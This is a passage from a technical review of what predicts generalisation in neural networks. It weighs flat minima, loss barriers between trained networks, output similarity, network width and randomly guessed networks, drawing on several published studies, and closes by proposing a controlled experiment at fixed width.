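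For flatness, they used the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian. For connectivity, they trained a curve between two networks and measured how far the training error rose above the average of the two ends. This is an upper bound on the path barrier in training error, and possibly a loose one, because a single trainable network determines the shape of the curve. The third property was the similarity of the two networks' outputs,

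$$s(A,B)=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}.$$

Here $K_A$ is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Each entry measures how similar network A's outputs for the two inputs are, relative to the average. The angle brackets again mean the sum of the products of matching entries. Two networks with the same outputs have a similarity of 1. Yang and colleagues used blends of training images as inputs because networks that fit the training data would already agree on the original images.

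Test accuracy was highest where the networks were well connected, the minima were flat and the outputs were similar. But the three properties did not always change together, as the table shows.

| Change | Test accuracy | Sharpness | Connectivity | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening networks that already have flat minima | Higher | Almost the same | Better | Higher |
| More training data | Higher | Higher | Worse | Higher |
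| More wrong labels | Lower | Almost the same | Worse | Lower |

Sharpness was the least reliable predictor of test error. With 10% wrong labels and a constant learning rate, the narrow networks with the best test accuracy had sharp minima and had not fitted their training data. Networks of the same width that reached almost zero training loss had flatter minima but lower test accuracy. Lower weight decay also made the minima of wide networks flatter, although weight decay usually improves generalisation.

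Connectivity and test accuracy rose or fell together when the width or the quality of the labels changed, but they moved in opposite directions when the amount of data changed. Verpoort and Lee had also found only low barriers in deep networks trained on little data. A low barrier can therefore mean only that a network has few examples to fit.

The similarity of outputs matched test accuracy in all three cases, but it is partly another way of measuring accuracy. Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of inputs must agree on at least 90% of inputs, while two that are each wrong on 40% may agree on as few as 20%. Wider networks also vary less between runs, so their outputs are more similar whether or not the barrier matters.

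### The argument for flat minima

The usual argument for flat minima treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the minimum of the test loss is a distance $u$ away from the trained weights and the curvature is $h$, the test loss at those weights is about $\tfrac12hu^2$ above its minimum. The same shift raises the test loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, trace this argument to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1995 and to Keskar and colleagues in 2016. Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test performance, as the argument predicts.

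The argument assumes that the shift is equally large for sharp and flat minima, which is not always true. Suppose the single-neuron network from the first section learns to output 1, but the correct test output is 1.1. Every solution that fits the training data perfectly then has a test loss of $\tfrac12(0.1)^2=0.005$, whether its sharpness is 2 or 100. The nearest test minimum is about 0.07 away from the flat solution but only 0.01 away from the sharp one, so the shorter distance cancels the higher curvature.

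### Sharpness in a large comparison

Sharpness predicted generalisation well overall in the largest early comparison, but poorly when only the width changed. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven training and design choices, with three options for each, to produce $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not reveal which networks generalised better. They compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. Almost all the networks had training errors below 1%, so the gap was close to the test error.

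The table shows how well four measures of sharpness ranked the networks. Each is based on how far the weights can change before training error reaches 10%. The change is either random or the most harmful possible, and the scaled versions take the size of each weight into account. The score is Kendall's rank correlation, which is $2p-1$ if the measure ranks a share $p$ of pairs correctly. The first three columns compare networks that differ only in the choice named.

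| Measure | Learning rate | Batch size | Width | All networks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most harmful change | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Random change | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.09 | 0.29 |
| Most harmful change, scaled | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Random change, scaled | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

When only the width differed, the best measure ranked about 63% of pairs correctly. Always choosing the wider network would have been right about 59% of the time, so measuring sharpness added little. The last row gives the score of the true gap after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even this reached only 0.36 for width, so networks of different widths must have had similar gaps, which made them hard to rank by any measure.

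*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticises the use of averages in this comparison. It tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues and found, for each, at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures of generalisation are fragile, and the measures it examines include several based on flatness.

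### Sharpness at a fixed architecture

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, so neither width nor depth could produce a correlation. They used a measure that is not affected by rescaling the weights,

$$S(w)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|w_i|}L(w+\delta)-L(w),$$

which allows each weight $w_i$ to change by at most a fixed fraction $\rho$ of its size. In the single-neuron network with $\rho=0.1$, this adaptive sharpness is about 0.022 at every perfect solution.

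Adaptive sharpness did not predict test error in any of the large-scale experiments. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero or negative. The experiments also included 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which of these did best on ordinary test images, and the sharper models did better on unusual images such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

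To check whether large datasets or incomplete training had caused these results, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, those with lower sharpness had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the sharpness measure adjusted for the networks' confidence. For the transformers, the correlation was −0.68 with one version of the measure.

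The learning rate explains some of these contradictions. Higher rates usually led to flatter minima, as one would expect from the edge of stability. A high rate also often improves test accuracy when a ResNet trains from scratch, so flatness seems to help. But fine-tuning a pretrained model at a high rate can damage what it has already learned, so the flatter models do worse on unusual images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. They study a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. With a suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness at a minimum is $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and the worst-case sharpness is $\max_i|\beta_i|$. Both are 1 for the solution (1, 0, 0, 0), but for (½, ½, ½, ½) the average-case sharpness is 2 and the worst-case sharpness is ½. The average-case measure therefore favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients,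 and the worst-case measure favours evenly spread ones. Which kind of solution generalises better depends on the true coefficients.

There is also evidence that flat minima are linked to low test error. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains networks to have low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of their weights, often improves test accuracy. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) found that networks deliberately trained to fit the training data but fail on the test data end in very sharp minima. Ordinary training doesn't produce such extreme solutions, so this result doesn't show that sharpness can rank ordinarily trained networks by test error. Opinions still differ, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the advantage of flat minima as fairly robust despite the counterexamples.

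### Width as a common cause

If widening a network lowers its barriers, sharpness and test error through separate mechanisms, all three will be correlated even if none affects the others. Suppose width accounts for 80% of the variation in the barrier and 80% of the variation in test error, and both fall steadily as width grows. Across networks of all widths, the two will have a correlation of 0.8, even if they are unrelated among networks of the same width.

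Jiang and colleagues warn about this problem, using depth as an example. In their experiment, a measure that reflected only depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would have a correlation of 0.36 with the generalisation gap. One of the sharpness measures scored only slightly higher. When they instead changed one choice at a time and averaged over all seven choices, the depth measure scored only 0.11 and the best sharpness measure 0.52. Depth alone therefore does not explain why that sharpness measure correlates with the generalisation gap.

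They also tested whether sharpness still helps predict the gap when one already knows some of the training and design choices. For any two known choices, the best sharpness measure removed at least 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap. Measuring the gap itself with noise of 5 percentage points would remove about as much. But the other five choices could still influence both sharpness and the gap.

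Reordering a network's neurons changes its plain linear barrier with another network, and rescaling its weights changes its ordinary sharpness. Both can be done without changing the network's function, so its test error stays the same. This means that neither the plain barrier nor ordinary sharpness can determine test error by itself. The aligned barrier and adaptive sharpness correct for these changes, so they are better candidates for causes of low test error.

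### Networks found by guessing

Researchers can separate the effects of training from those of the landscape by finding networks without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network fitted every training example. With very few examples, these networks were about as accurate on test data as those trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). This supports the volume hypothesis, that solutions which generalise well take up more of weight space than those that do not. The hypothesis corresponds to the third meaning of flatness, a large volume of low loss.

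Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD and guessing had performed similarly because of an unusual choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight between −1 and 1, which made the networks' scores very large. As soon as such a network fitted its examples, its loss was so small that SGD almost stopped. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks for each method. With these starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did not improve.

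They then varied the width of three kinds of network. SGD found more accurate networks as width increased, but the accuracy of guessed networks hardly changed, apart from a slight rise in one kind at small widths. The chance of guessing a network that fits the training data also stayed the same. If wide networks generalised better because good solutions filled a larger share of weight space, the guessed networks should have improved too. In these experiments, the benefit of width therefore came from which solutions SGD found. Greater depth made guessed networks worse and never improved the networks SGD found.

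Chiang and colleagues concluded that width increases the volume of good solutions after comparing guessed networks of different widths at the same loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein show that this adjustment affects wide and narrow networks differently. When they instead adjusted for how quickly the output changes with the input, accuracy at a fixed loss fell with width. The conclusion can therefore depend on how researchers adjust the loss when comparing widths, and sharpness comparisons have the same problem.

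Guessing is practical only for tiny tasks. Random answers match all 16 labels in a two-class task about once in 65,536 tries, and all 32 labels about once in 4 billion. Peleg and Hein therefore used at most 32 training images, so their findings may not apply to larger datasets. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) calls the volume hypothesis an open question for wide and deep networks.

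Recent theory shows that guessed networks can generalise, but does not show that width helps. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ that they draw uniformly from all those that fit $n$ examples, with weights inside a fixed range. They assume that a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, closely approximates the true function. With high probability, the guessed network is then wrong by more than a small tolerance on at most a share

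$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{wd\,WD}{n}\right)$$

of new inputs.

The proof compares the volume of good networks with the volume of bad networks that also fit the data. A large network can contain a copy of the small one if the copied neurons receive almost no input from the others. This restricts only about $wW$ of the $W^2$ weights per layer, so good networks fill a volume that is small but not negligible. A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits all $n$ examples with a probability of only about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With enough examples, the bad networks that fit the data therefore take up much less volume than the good ones.

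If the width doubles, this bound doubles, while the number of weights roughly quadruples. The theorem explains why a very wide network need not overfit badly, even when its weights are chosen at random, but not why widening should lower test error, because the error can rise, fall or stay the same while its upper bound rises.

### Barriers between different strategies

A barrier can also be a sign that two networks have learned different rules, even when they are equally wide and do about equally well on ordinary test data. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can get most examples right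 by checking whether the two sentences share the same words, but this rule fails on pairs such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

Juneja and colleagues measured plain linear barriers in loss on ordinary validation data. They found two groups of models, with low barriers within each group and higher ones between the groups. One group tended to rely on shared words and failed on the difficult pairs, while the other did better. A similar split appeared in the task of recognising questions with the same meaning.

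They grouped the models by the convexity gap, which is the largest linear barrier between any two points on the line joining two models. Suppose the loss along a line goes from 0.20 down to 0.10, up to 0.15, down to 0.10 and back to 0.20. The ordinary linear barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.05. A model's group predicted its performance on the difficult pairs much better than its sharpness did.

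A low barrier between two models indicated that they used a similar strategy, whether good or bad. The models that relied on shared words also had low barriers between them, so low barriers don't necessarily indicate good generalisation. The two groups also differed somewhat in ordinary test accuracy, not only in how they handled difficult examples. Matching the attention heads' neurons left their order unchanged, which suggests that reordering would not remove the barriers, although the search may have missed a better order.

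### A test at fixed width

A decisive experiment would change the barrier while keeping the width, data, learning rate and final training loss the same. For example, researchers could train a set of reference networks, then train new ones with an extra penalty on the loss halfway between each new network and a matched reference. A second group would train without the penalty, and a third with a term that raises the barrier. Because a barrier is defined for a pair of networks, researchers would need a score for each new network to compare with its test error. They could use its average aligned barrier with reference networks not used in its training. Separate groups could train with a penalty on adaptive sharpness.

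The experiment would need to cover several widths. If lower barriers explain the benefit of width, narrow networks should approach the test error of wide ones when their barriers are made equally low, and wide networks should lose much of their advantage when their barriers are raised. If test error still depends mainly on width after these changes, the lower barrier is probably only a side effect of width.

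A penalty might also improve test error for reasons unrelated to the barrier. Changing the barrier with two or more unrelated methods would help to check this, because if the barrier matters, test error should follow it whichever method is used. A penalty could also fail to help even if barriers do matter. Jiang and colleagues warn that optimising a measure directly can make training harder, or may only repeat what the training method already does implicitly. The experiment would need a manageable number of networks. If test accuracy varies between runs by about 0.4 percentage points, as in the more accurate CIFAR-10 group of Barannikov and colleagues, the difference between two groups of 50 networks would have a standard error of about 0.08 points.
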